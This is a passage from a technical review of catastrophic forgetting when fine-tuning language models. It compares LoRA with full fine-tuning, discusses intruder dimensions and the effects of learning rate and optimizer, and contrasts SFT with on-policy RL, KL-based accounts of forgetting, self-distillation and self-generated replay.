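This kind of uncertainty can't explain the largest rises in loss, however. Suppose fine-tuning on arXiv papers has cut the probability that a model assigns to "this is ordinary web text" to one in a thousand. If the model uses context well, the first tokens of a passage correct this mistake, which adds at most log 1,000, or about 6.9, to the total loss on the passage. Spread over the 1,024 tokens of a passage in Bethune and colleagues' experiments, that is 0.007 per token, about a hundredth of the 0.68 in the worked example. The rest must come from something that persists through the passage, such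 as a shift in the hidden states, a weaker ability to use context, or erasure.

Joshi and colleagues' results point to an at least partial loss of access. Scores fell mostly on tests where the model had to write out an answer, such as a program, a mathematical solution or a refusal, while scores on multiple-choice tests remained fairly stable. However, the two groups of tests cover different abilities, and choosing an answer takes less knowledge than producing one. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same abilities in both formats.

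Mixing the two kinds of loss in one number could also make the laws unreliable for long training runs. In the artificial grammar that Luo, Lee and colleagues studied, the model stopped using old rules much faster than it lost its representations of them. A law fitted to 260 steps might describe only the fast process and so fail to predict the slow one.

Bethune and colleagues' experiments could be turned into a recovery test with little extra compute. Mixing 600,000 tokens of pretraining text into the fine-tuning data prevented most of the rise in loss, but this doesn't show whether the knowledge would otherwise have been erased or only become inaccessible. To find out, one could fine-tune without any pretraining text, then train briefly on the same 600,000 tokens and measure the loss on other pretraining text. A sample that small can't contain most of what the model learned from billions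 of tokens, so whatever part of the rise disappeared would mostly have come from knowledge the model still had but couldn't access. Repeating the test across model sizes and datasets would give separate scaling laws for inaccessible and erased knowledge.

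## Whether low-rank adapters learn less and forget less

Many researchers expect LoRA to forget less than full fine-tuning because it can change each weight matrix in only a few directions. The main evidence comes from Biderman and colleagues, who concluded that LoRA learns less and forgets less. It may forget less simply because it learns less, as Kalajdzievski's linear fit would suggest, or it may forget less even when it learns the new task just as well. Only the second would be a real advantage, since a developer who accepts less learning can also reduce forgetting by lowering the learning rate or stopping early.

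### The original comparison

Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics, using continued pretraining in some runs and instruction data in others. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, attached the adapters to all the main matrices, and searched for the best learning rate for each method. They measured learning with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They measured forgetting by averaging accuracy on ARC-Challenge and two tests of common sense, HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

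Scores in the table are percentages. The LoRA figures are for rank 256, except the 50.9, which is for rank 64. The new-task columns show each method's best score, while the old-task scores come mostly from late in training, so a method's new-task and old-task scores in the same row don't always come from the same model.

| Training data | New task, full | New task, LoRA | Old tasks, full | Old tasks, LoRA |
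|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Code, instructions | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 |
| Mathematics, instructions | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

The claim that LoRA learns less and forgets less holds best for continued pretraining on code. LoRA kept 7.2 points more of the old abilities than full fine-tuning, but it needed 20 billion tokens to reach roughly the HumanEval score that full fine-tuning reached after 4 billion. The final gap on HumanEval was 3.9 points, or about six problems out of 164, but it grew fairly steadily during training.

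In continued pretraining on mathematics, LoRA learned much less than full fine-tuning and forgot almost as much. The mathematical web pages were largely ordinary English sentences and caused the least forgetting of the four datasets, so LoRA had little forgetting to prevent.

LoRA compared best with full fine-tuning on the code instructions. At rank 256, it roughly matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and forgot less, although full fine-tuning did better when the models had several attempts at each problem, up to about 64. The lower ranks that most developers use did not match full fine-tuning. After four passes through the data, rank 16 scored 35.8% and rank 64 scored 41.7%.

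Biderman and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion than their title suggests. They found it hard to conclude that LoRA and full fine-tuning trade learning against forgetting in fundamentally different ways, because the pattern varied by dataset. LoRA seemed to offer the better trade-off for code, and full fine-tuning for mathematics.

### The learning-forgetting frontier

Comparing two methods fairly requires knowing each one's learning-forgetting frontier, which is the best retention of old abilities it can reach at each level of performance on the new task. Researchers estimate the frontier by training many models with different settings, plotting performance on old tasks against performance on the new one, and discarding every model that another beats on both.

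Suppose full fine-tuning gains 30 points on a new task and loses 10 on old ones, while LoRA gains 25 and loses 5. These two results don't establish which method forgets less for the same amount of learning. If a lower learning rate brings full fine-tuning's gain down to 25 points, LoRA has an advantage if full fine-tuning still loses 8 points on old tasks, but not if it loses only 4.

Biderman and colleagues plotted each method's results as training got longer, using the learning rate that was best for the new task. Their curves therefore leave out models trained at lower learning rates, which may learn nearly as much and forget far less.

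### Intruder dimensions

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning when both methods reached equivalent accuracy. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small model for classifying text, on six tasks. Full fine-tuning worsened the model's predictions on its pretraining text more than LoRA did.

They also found that the two methods change the weights differently. They split each weight matrix, before and after fine-tuning, into pieces σuvᵀ like those that Palit and colleagues used to edit OLMo 2. Then they looked at the output directions u of the ten strongest pieces in the new matrix, the ones with the largest σ. They called a new direction u′ an intruder dimension if it was unlike every old one:

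max |cos(u′, uᵢ)| < ε,

where the maximum runs over all the old directions uᵢ and ε is a chosen threshold. A direction can meet this condition even though the old ones span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, a direction spread evenly over all 4,096 old ones has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

LoRA produced intruder dimensions in Llama 2 at ranks up to 256, while full fine-tuning produced almost none. In a model trained on mathematics, the intruder dimensions disappeared when the rank rose to 2,048. A low-rank update has to fit its whole effect into a few directions, which probably makes some of them strong enough to stand out.

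To test whether these directions cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix:

W(edited) = W(tuned) − (1 − λ) σ u vᵀ.

Removing 70% of the intruder's strength (λ = 0.3) in a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics at rank 256 reduced forgetting by a third and accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Weakening a pretrained direction of similar strength increased forgetting. That control is rather weak, because a pretrained direction presumably holds something the model learned in pretraining. Weakening another part of the LoRA update would be a closer comparison.

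Intruder dimensions can't explain why full fine-tuning forgot more in the single-task tests, because the fully fine-tuned models had hardly any. They better explain why some LoRA models forget more than others. When the researchers varied LoRA's learning rate on one RoBERTa task, the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the loss on pretraining text. At high learning rates, LoRA forgot more than the fully fine-tuned baseline. LoRA also forgot more when α, which sets the strength of the correction, was fixed at 8 than when α was twice the rank, although accuracy on the new task was the same.

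LoRA did worse still when trained on six tasks in sequence. After each task, the researchers merged the adapter into the weights and started a new one. Intruder dimensions accumulated, and LoRA lost performance on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning at every rank tested, with the lowest ranks losing the most.

### Full fine-tuning at lower learning rates

The learning rate explains much of the disagreement between studies. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, compared how LoRA and full fine-tuning trade off learning against forgetting. They fine-tuned GPT-2-small on mathematics, general instructions and code at a range of learning rates, and included models saved partway through each run. For every LoRA model, they could find a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Higher LoRA ranks generally gave better trade-offs than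 lower ones, so restricting the update seemed to make the trade-off worse.

They found the same with Llama-2-7B after one pass through MetaMathQA, the mathematics instruction data Biderman and colleagues had used. When they kept only the learning rate that was best for the new task, they reproduced the older result that LoRA learns less and forgets less. At a lower learning rate, full fine-tuning could also learn less and forget less, and it then balanced learning and forgetting better than LoRA did.

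The results are compatible because, as Joshi and colleagues found, the last few points of gain from full fine-tuning can come with a loss of many points in older abilities. A comparison at the best learning rate for the new task therefore shows full fine-tuning at the end of its frontier where it forgets most. LoRA at its own best rate may stop at a point with less forgetting, which makes it seem to preserve older abilities better even if its frontier is worse.

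This doesn't settle the question for code. The test on the 7-billion-weight model used only mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had already found that full fine-tuning gave a better trade-off. LoRA's clearest advantage at equal learning was on code instructions, and the evidence against that advantage comes from GPT-2-small. Repeating the code experiment on Llama-2-7B with a full range of learning rates would test this directly.

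Shuttleworth and colleagues' result at equal accuracy has a similar limitation. Their learning-rate experiment varied the rate for LoRA but included only one fully fine-tuned baseline. A gentler full fine-tuning run might have reached the same accuracy with less forgetting.

### Why the optimizer matters

Liu and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning forgets least when it uses the same optimizer as pretraining, an effect they call optimizer-model consistency. They pretrained GPT-2 models with AdamW, a version of Adam, and with Muon, a newer optimizer. Each model had the best tradeoff between learning and forgetting when they fine-tuned it with its pretraining optimizer. Fine-tuning with plain gradient descent could teach the new tasks reasonably well but caused much more forgetting for the same amount of learning.

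Their explanation starts with how much an update can disturb a layer's output on old text. If the weights change by ΔW, the output for an input x changes by ΔWx. Since an Adam step moves each weight by at most about η, no number in the output can change by more than about

η (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x(k)|).

This limit is lowest when x is sparse, meaning that only a few of its components are far from zero. For an input of length 1 with 1,000 components, the limit is η if one component is 1 and the rest are zero. If all the components are equal, each is about 0.032 and the limit is about 32η. The limit for Muon's updates depends on the length of x, not on its sparsity.

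In the experiments, layers in models pretrained with AdamW received much sparser inputs than layers in models pretrained with Muon. Further AdamW steps should therefore do less harm to a model pretrained with AdamW. LoRA usually uses Adam too, but applies it to the small matrices A and B. The resulting change in their product doesn't have the form of an Adam step on W, which may be part of LoRA's disadvantage. However, the theory makes simplifying assumptions, and low rank could also matter in other ways.

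### A comparison with matched learning

When low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning learn the same amount, one does not necessarily forget less than the other. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on four sets of multiple-choice questions, then trained it on the questions it got wrong. They counted how many of those it learned to answer correctly, and how many questions it had answered correctly before training but got wrong afterwards.

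| Questions | Learned, full | Learned, LoRA | Forgotten, full | Forgotten, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 168 | 168 | 188 | 176 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 191 | 193 | 264 | 286 |
| ARC-Challenge | 104 | 104 | 88 | 79 |
| CommonsenseQA | 86 | 86 | 163 | 164 |
| Total | 549 | 551 | 703 | 705 |

The totals are almost identical, so LoRA gave no protection here. But both methods used plain gradient descent, and with both the model forgot more answers than it learned. When Yang and colleagues switched to Adam for full fine-tuning, the model learned 647 MMLU questions, nearly four times as many as with gradient descent, and forgot 203, only slightly more than before.

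The matched comparison was therefore far from full fine-tuning's frontier, and perhaps from LoRA's too. It also covered only one LoRA setup, with rank 16 and adapters only on the attention matrices. It shows that freezing the original weights doesn't guarantee less forgetting, but it doesn't show which method would do better with good settings.

### LoRA against other adapters

Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, compared ordinary LoRA with five other adapter methods. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method and trained each selected setup three times. LoRA caused the smallest average rise in loss on Wikipedia text in four of six mathematics settings and both programming settings. LoRA also disturbed unrelated images least in three of four settings with an image generator.

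That makes nine wins in 12 settings, all over other adapters. The six methods did not include full fine-tuning, so the result can't show whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning does.

The methods also did not always learn equally well. After programming training on Llama-3.1-8B, loss rose by 0.011 with LoRA and by 0.043 with PiSSA, a method that builds its adapter from the strongest directions of the original matrix. PiSSA scored 40.5% on one programming test and LoRA 37.0%, but LoRA scored about a point higher on another. In one mathematics setting, LoRA was tuned to a high learning rate and then forgot the most of the six methods.

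Li and colleagues also reviewed 64 papers that each introduced an adapter method and compared it with trained baselines. Only seven reported using separate validation data to choose among at least three learning rates for both the new method and its main baseline. Many published rankings of these methods may therefore reflect the training settings as much as the methods themselves.

### When LoRA learns as much

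Whether LoRA learns less also depends on the conditions. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with ranks from 1 to 512, searching over learning rates in each case. On instruction and reasoning datasets of ordinary size, LoRA with a high enough rank matched the final loss of full fine-tuning in the same number of steps.

This required adapters on all the layers, especially the feed-forward blocks, which contain most of the weights. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse even when they had as many trainable weights. Large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank didn't help. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning.

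In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1, probably because this kind of training supplies little information. If each attempted answer yields about one bit (whether it is correct), 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each supply about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights.

The same kind of estimate can be used to predict when capacity should limit LoRA. Thinking Machines cites a storage capacity of about 2 bits per weight and estimates that typical training text contains about one unpredictable bit per token. A rank-256 adapter for Llama-2-7B has about 640 million weights, so it could store around 1.3 billion bits. The 20 billion tokens of code that Biderman and colleagues used for continued pretraining would contain about 15 times as many unpredictable bits. When its capacity runs short, LoRA keeps learning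 but needs more training for each further improvement.

Capacity is a poor explanation for LoRA's shortfall on the code instructions. That dataset had 73 million tokens, or roughly 73 million bits, and a rank-64 adapter could store about 320 million bits, yet the adapter scored well below full fine-tuning on HumanEval. Some other limit must have mattered, such as the training settings or the number of directions in which the adapter could change the model. Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning made changes with a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical adapter. But this doesn't prove that the task needed so many directions, because random variation between batches also adds directions to an update.

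### Low forgetting after little learning

A small experiment with BERT, an older model for classifying text, shows how a poor learning rate can make LoRA seem to protect against forgetting. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) trained BERT on four sentence-classification tasks in a row. Over five runs, full fine-tuning lost an average of 19.9 percentage points of accuracy on the earlier tasks, while LoRA lost only 0.6. Full fine-tuning still had the higher final accuracy, at 64.5% compared with 59.5% for LoRA.

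These figures also imply how much each method had learned in the first place. Forgetting is an average over the first three tasks, so average accuracy just after training on each of the four tasks was

full fine-tuning: 64.5 + ¾ × 19.9 ≈ 79%,

LoRA: 59.5 + ¾ × 0.6 ≈ 60%.

Always choosing the most common answer would also average about 60% on these four datasets. The LoRA model seems to have learned very little, so it had little to forget. Both methods used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is ordinary for full fine-tuning of BERT but far too low for LoRA if the tenfold difference that Thinking Machines found applies here.

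Pandey attributes the low forgetting mainly to the frozen weights rather than to low rank. In a related experiment, training only the final classifier led to 3.1% forgetting, close to the 2.6% with LoRA on every layer. But freezing most of a model also limits what it can learn, so forgetting scores alone can't show whether freezing protected what the model already knew or the model was undertrained on the new task.

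A learning rate that is too high can also make LoRA look like a weak learner. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, an October 2026 study of classifiers for unsafe prompts, reports that full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2.1 points over 15 runs of each at preset learning rates. Each preset rate was four times the best rate for that method, which lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. The choice of rate could therefore account for the whole 2.1-point difference.

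### Whether LoRA prevents erasure

No study discussed here shows that LoRA protects stored information better than full fine-tuning, because none of them applies a matched recovery test to both. Biderman and colleagues' three tests of old abilities do rule out the simplest kind of format loss, in which a model writes its answer in the wrong form, because they compare the probabilities of fixed answer options. But a shift in the model's hidden states could still make it prefer the wrong option while the knowledge remained in the weights.

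These tests may also miss much of the loss users would notice, since most of the forgetting Joshi and colleagues measured was in written answers. The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning might be larger or smaller in such answers.

LoRA can cause severe loss of access. The model that Tang and colleagues repaired had been fine-tuned with LoRA. Its MATH score had fallen to zero, but most of its ability was probably still there. Something similar may have happened when Pandey extended the BERT series to six tasks. Accuracy on one early task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, fell by about 36 points. Roughly 68% of the pairs in that dataset do mean the same thing, so a model that switched from always answering "yes" to always answering "no" would lose about 36 points without losing any knowledge.

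The intruder edit also partly tests whether lost abilities can be recovered. Weakening one direction per matrix, in an adapter with up to 256 directions per matrix, undid a third of the damage without any old data, so that third was probably a loss of access to what the model had already learned. However, the edit also moves the model partway back towards its original weights, and it has no counterpart for full fine-tuning.

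Shuttleworth and colleagues came closest to testing erasure when they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence. Before testing an old task, they trained a new output classifier for it, so a bias in the old classifier could not lower the score. LoRA still did worse than full fine-tuning. This suggests that repeated LoRA training did more damage to the internal representations, at least to the information that a simple classifier can use. However, the new classifiers learned from labelled examples of the old tasks, so they may have relearned part of what they were meant to test.

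There is a mathematical reason why a single adapter might limit erasure. If the matrix A maps an input x to zero, then

W′x = Wx + γBAx = Wx,

and the layer treats that input exactly as before. With rank 16 and inputs of 4,096 numbers, at least 4,080 independent directions have this property. Full fine-tuning can alter the layer's response to all 4,096. But nearly every real input also has some component outside those protected directions, and a push along a single direction is enough to produce a common shift like the one that hid facts in Palit and colleagues' experiments.

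Low rank may therefore protect better against erasure than against loss of access. If so, a LoRA model and a fully fine-tuned one could do equally badly on old questions, but the LoRA model would recover more after brief retraining on half of them. Zheng and colleagues' invented biographies would be suitable for testing this, provided both models first learned the new facts equally well.

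## Training on the model's own outputs

Developers can reduce forgetting by choosing different training text, as well as by using LoRA to limit how the weights can change. A model that imitates answers from people or from another model has to learn their wording, length and layout along with whatever makes them correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves for a simplified classifier that learning such stylistic preferences can disrupt old predictions even when every example is correct. A model's own answers are already fairly probable under its current weights, so training on them may change the model less.

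Training data is on-policy if the current model generated it and off-policy if it came from elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers, usually uses off-policy data, while reinforcement learning (RL) usually uses on-policy data. In GRPO, a common RL algorithm, the model generates several answers to each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

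### Two directions of KL divergence

The usual explanation for the difference between SFT and RL relies on the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. For a target distribution p and a model q,

forward KL = KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)),

reverse KL = KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)).

SFT minimizes forward KL to the source of its training answers. Forward KL averages over the source's outputs and is large if the model rarely produces them. RL with a penalty for moving away from the starting model minimizes reverse KL, which averages over the model's own outputs and is large if the target rarely produces them. The target in this case is a copy of the starting model, reweighted to make high-scoring answers more probable.

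Suppose a model shows an old behaviour with probability β and a new one with probability 1 − β. Suppose also that it performs both perfectly and that the two never produce the same output. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that, in this case, forward KL to data with only the new behaviour is log(1/(1 − β)). The table compares this with both directions of KL to a target that keeps the old behaviour at 75% probability.

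| Old behaviour's share, β | Forward KL, new data only | Forward KL, 75% old target | Reverse KL, 75% old target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| 0% | 0 | infinite | 1.39 |

Training on new data alone removes the old behaviour completely, because any probability left on it could have gone to the new data. Forward and reverse KL both preserve the old behaviour if the target includes it. With a target that excludes it, reverse KL would be infinite until β, the model's probability of the old behaviour, reached zero. In this example, whether the old behaviour survives therefore depends on the target, and the direction of the divergence doesn't affect where training ends.

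The direction of the KL divergence can still affect the path that training takes. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) simulated a model with two bell-shaped peaks, one near the old behaviour and a smaller one that had to move to the new behaviour. They measured each behaviour's overlap with the model on a scale from 0 to 1. When forward KL training on new samples had raised overlap with the new behaviour by 0.9, overlap with the old behaviour had fallen by 0.12. Reverse KL training moved the smaller peak and left the other largely intact. When the model had only one peak, reverse KL did slightly worse, reducing overlap with the old behaviour by 0.70, compared with 0.64 for forward KL. Reverse KL also began to cause forgetting in the two-peak model when the new behaviour was further away.

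### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT and RL on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They trained it on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and measured forgetting on six general benchmarks. The RL runs used GRPO, rewarding only correct answers and adding no penalty for moving away from the original model. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings to estimate the best achievable trade-off between learning and forgetting. As the new skill improved, the old abilities stayed almost level under RL but declined under SFT, most sharply after mathematics training.

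To find out what determines forgetting, they built a small image classifier that they could train hundreds of times. It learned to recognize clothing and to label handwritten digits by parity, so that any even label was correct for a 4. They then trained it further on parity alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. The best predictor was

KL(original model ‖ fine-tuned model), averaged over inputs from the new task.

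A quadratic curve in this KL divergence explained 96% of the variance in forgetting, whether the model was trained with SFT or RL. Measures of change in the weights explained 34% to 58%, and measures of change in the hidden states explained 52% to 55%. In the language models, the KL curve explained 71%.

The digit task also shows how two equally correct models can differ in their distance from the original. Suppose the original classifier gives a picture of a 4 a 60% chance of an even label, spread equally over the five even digits. RL can remove the odd labels and rescale the rest, so that each even label has a 20% chance. The result has a KL divergence from the original of log(1/0.6), or 0.51. SFT on data that labels every even digit "0" moves all the probability to a label that started at 12%, which gives a divergence of log(1/0.12), or 2.12. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that RL converges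 to the closest fully correct solution, under assumptions that neural networks generally don't meet.

To test whether KL divergence causes forgetting, which the close fit alone doesn't show, researchers chose SFT labels that were correct but as close as possible to the original model's predictions. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL did. In language models, *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that penalizing KL divergence from the original model nearly eliminated forgetting in LoRA fine-tuning but somewhat reduced learning. Combining a penalty a tenth as strong with replay of text resembling the pretraining data cut forgetting more than sevenfold without reducing learning.

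But KL divergence predicts forgetting less reliably across different tasks and methods. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, its linear correlation with forgetting was 0.52, which accounts for about 27% of the variance. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 14.0 points on other tasks after an SFT run with a divergence of 3.0, but only 0.9 points after an RL run on a different task with a divergence of 34.9. Longer answers may explain some of this gap, since divergence adds up over tokens. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* used divergence per token and found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and an often negative one on another, with only six runs on each. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found no association between KL divergence and old-task accuracy in models trained with GRPO.

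### Whether the data or the objective matters

Besides training on the model's own outputs, GRPO differs from SFT in that it makes poor answers less probable and often includes a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, a version of RL that trained only on the model's correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while an off-policy method that also learned from wrong answers behaved like SFT. This suggests that GRPO causes less forgetting than SFT because its data is on-policy.

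Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion weights. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when Llama models trained on instruction following. They also tried REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement. The SFT answers came from a larger Llama model.

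| New task | Gain, SFT | Gain, REINFORCE | Gain, GRPO | Loss elsewhere, SFT | Loss elsewhere, REINFORCE | Loss elsewhere, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 17.8 | 18.4 | 27.8 | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 | 8.6 | 14.6 | 38.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Number puzzles | 25.5 | 7.5 | 60.4 | 36.4 | −0.8 | −0.5 |

REINFORCE learned little about the number puzzles, so its low forgetting on that task is only weak evidence that it limits forgetting. On MMLU, REINFORCE gained nearly as much as SFT without any loss elsewhere.

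However, training on the model's own answers did not always help. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers to every question from each starting model and used the correct ones for SFT. A one-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on MMLU lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when trained on the larger model's answers and 0.3 when trained with GRPO.

This is hard to reconcile with the theory in *RL's Razor*. Keeping only a model's correct answers gives samples from the fully correct distribution closest to the model's own, so SFT on them should do little harm. The model may have memorized particular answers instead of learning the distribution behind them, since training used at most five answers per question and a high learning rate. In another comparison, a learning rate ten times lower reduced forgetting, but the model gained less than at the higher rate, even with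 more training.

SFT worked better when the model wrote a new set of answers at the start of each pass through the data. It then matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT on the new task, with little or no forgetting. The training text therefore doesn't have to come from the current model at every step, as it does in RL, but regenerating it as the model changes does seem to help.

### Replications and a counterexample

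Later studies have repeated the basic comparison. *GFT* (2026) reports that SFT damaged the general reasoning of a small Qwen mathematics model and moved it furthest from the original, while GRPO largely preserved its abilities. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that further RL on several DeepSeek reasoning models barely affected instruction following. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) found that RL preserved more of the original model's circuits (groups of attention heads that work together on a task) than SFT did, but learned the new task more slowly.

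The most important counterexample comes from Joshi and colleagues, who repeated the MMLU experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B had lost 38.5 points on other tasks after SFT. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched GRPO's gain on MMLU and caused essentially no loss of other abilities. At least in this experiment, SFT can therefore preserve old abilities without on-policy data, and most of the original gap between SFT and GRPO came from the learning rate and batch size.

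This objection applies less to the frontiers in *RL's Razor* because they include SFT runs at five learning rates. But the lowest was 0.00001, and an even lower rate might have improved the SFT frontier. Joshi and colleagues did not rerun those experiments. On-policy training may still have a practical advantage if it works well over a wider range of settings than SFT does.

### Self-distillation

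RL needs a way to score answers, and many datasets contain only examples of good ones. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, turn such examples into on-policy training with a method called self-distillation fine-tuning, or SDFT. It uses one model in two roles:

1. The student sees a question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, sees the same question with an example answer. At each position in the student's text, it gives its own probabilities for the next token.
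3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The teacher tends to express the example's content in the model's usual style. On the tool-use task, the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42% of the problems, and the teacher solved all of them. The teacher diverged from the original model by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model trained with SFT.

SDFT also taught the model new facts. After training on material about 2025 natural disasters, the model answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after SFT on questions and answers. On questions that used the facts indirectly, the scores were 98% and 80%. Training on a fixed set of the teacher's answers worked less well than training on the student's own. In theory, the method should use reverse KL, but Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues got the best results with forward KL at each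 token. The source of the text therefore seems to matter more than the direction of the divergence.

The method takes about four times as long as SFT and depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. It did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model. It was also poor at teaching a model to write out its reasoning if the model didn't already do so.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues chose the settings for each method based only on performance on the new task, so Joshi and colleagues repeated the comparison with settings chosen for both learning and retention. On chemistry, SDFT gained 2.4 points more than SFT but lost 1.8 more elsewhere. The two methods were also close on tool use. On bar exam questions SDFT did better, gaining 3.4 points more than SFT and losing 4.5 fewer elsewhere. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates but, like SFT, it could forget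 heavily at high ones.

The training signal can be harmful even when the text is on-policy. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced a related method, SDPO, whose teacher sees feedback on the student's attempt, and reported a better balance between learning and forgetting than GRPO. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found the opposite when they trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. The model trained with GRPO ended with higher scores than the original in every category tested. SDPO with a fixed teacher learned mathematics and science faster, but its tool-use score fell from 48.9% before training to 9.9% at the end. When the teacher was updated quickly to follow the student, the model collapsed during the third task.

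GRPO and SDPO both train on the model's own text, so on-policy data can't explain the difference between them. GRPO gives each answer a single score, whereas SDPO gives a target for every token. Wang, Zhao and colleagues argue that SDPO therefore also reinforces the teacher's errors and formatting habits in the student, and that a frequently updated teacher then picks them up again from the student. Updating the teacher only every ten steps raised the average score after mathematics training from 65.3% to 71.8%.

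### Losing a behaviour's share or the behaviour itself

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan separate two kinds of forgetting in the mixture

q = β q(old) + (1 − β) q(new).

In mass forgetting, β falls to zero while q(old) may still be perfect, whereas in old-component drift q(old) itself changes. The analysis of both uses bell-shaped distributions of equal width whose centres are δ standard deviations apart.

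SFT on new data alone causes mass forgetting. If β = 1/(1 + e^(−φ)), gradient descent changes φ at the rate

(average probability that a new example belongs to the old component) − β.

This rate is negative even if the model already describes both behaviours correctly, so the old behaviour's share, β, keeps shrinking. If a fraction λ of the training data shows the old behaviour, β settles at λ instead.

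Minimizing reverse KL to a target that includes the old behaviour avoids the collapse. It can still change q(old), but only to the extent that the old and new behaviours overlap. If the two have equal shares and are δ standard deviations apart, the probability of mistaking an old output for a new one is at most ½e^(−δ²/8), which is 30% at δ = 2 and 0.6% at δ = 6.

Mass forgetting corresponds closely to loss of access. As in format loss, the model stops producing the old behaviour, but the information in q(old) is intact. Drift corresponds more loosely to erasure. If every output of the old behaviour shifted by the same amount, this would count as drift under the theory, even though subtracting the shift would restore the old behaviour.

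The theory also implies that SFT mostly hides old behaviour. As β falls, new examples affect q(old) less, so this component stops changing once the model no longer uses it. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan call this protection unimportant because the behaviour has already disappeared, but it would matter to a developer who wanted to recover that behaviour. Real networks offer less protection because old and new behaviours share weights, so further training can damage behaviours the model no longer uses.

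There are two other reasons to doubt that the theory fully explains RL's advantage. First, it assumes that RL's target already contains the old behaviour and that SFT's doesn't, but GRPO forgot little even without the KL penalty that would supply such a target. Second, it leaves out prompts. A real model can learn to answer chemistry questions in a new way without becoming less likely to write Python when asked, unless the training affects both through shared weights.

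### Replay without stored data

Developers can include old behaviour in the training target by mixing in pretraining text. If they don't have that text, they can generate a substitute with the original model, as Marek and colleagues did for the KL penalty in their Spanish experiments. The penalty is the forward KL from the original model to the fine-tuned one. This direction is usually blamed for SFT's forgetting, but here the target is the whole range of text that the original model produces. The replayed text is self-generated but not on-policy, because it comes from the original model and not the current one. Chen and colleagues also used the starting model's answers for SFT, but those covered only the new task.

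In a small test, a model with 2 million weights learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. Ordinary training destroyed its accuracy on each earlier task, but the model retained every task when training included examples of the earlier ones that it had generated itself. Marek and colleagues then pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting of the methods they tried, and self-generated text worked as well as real pretraining text.

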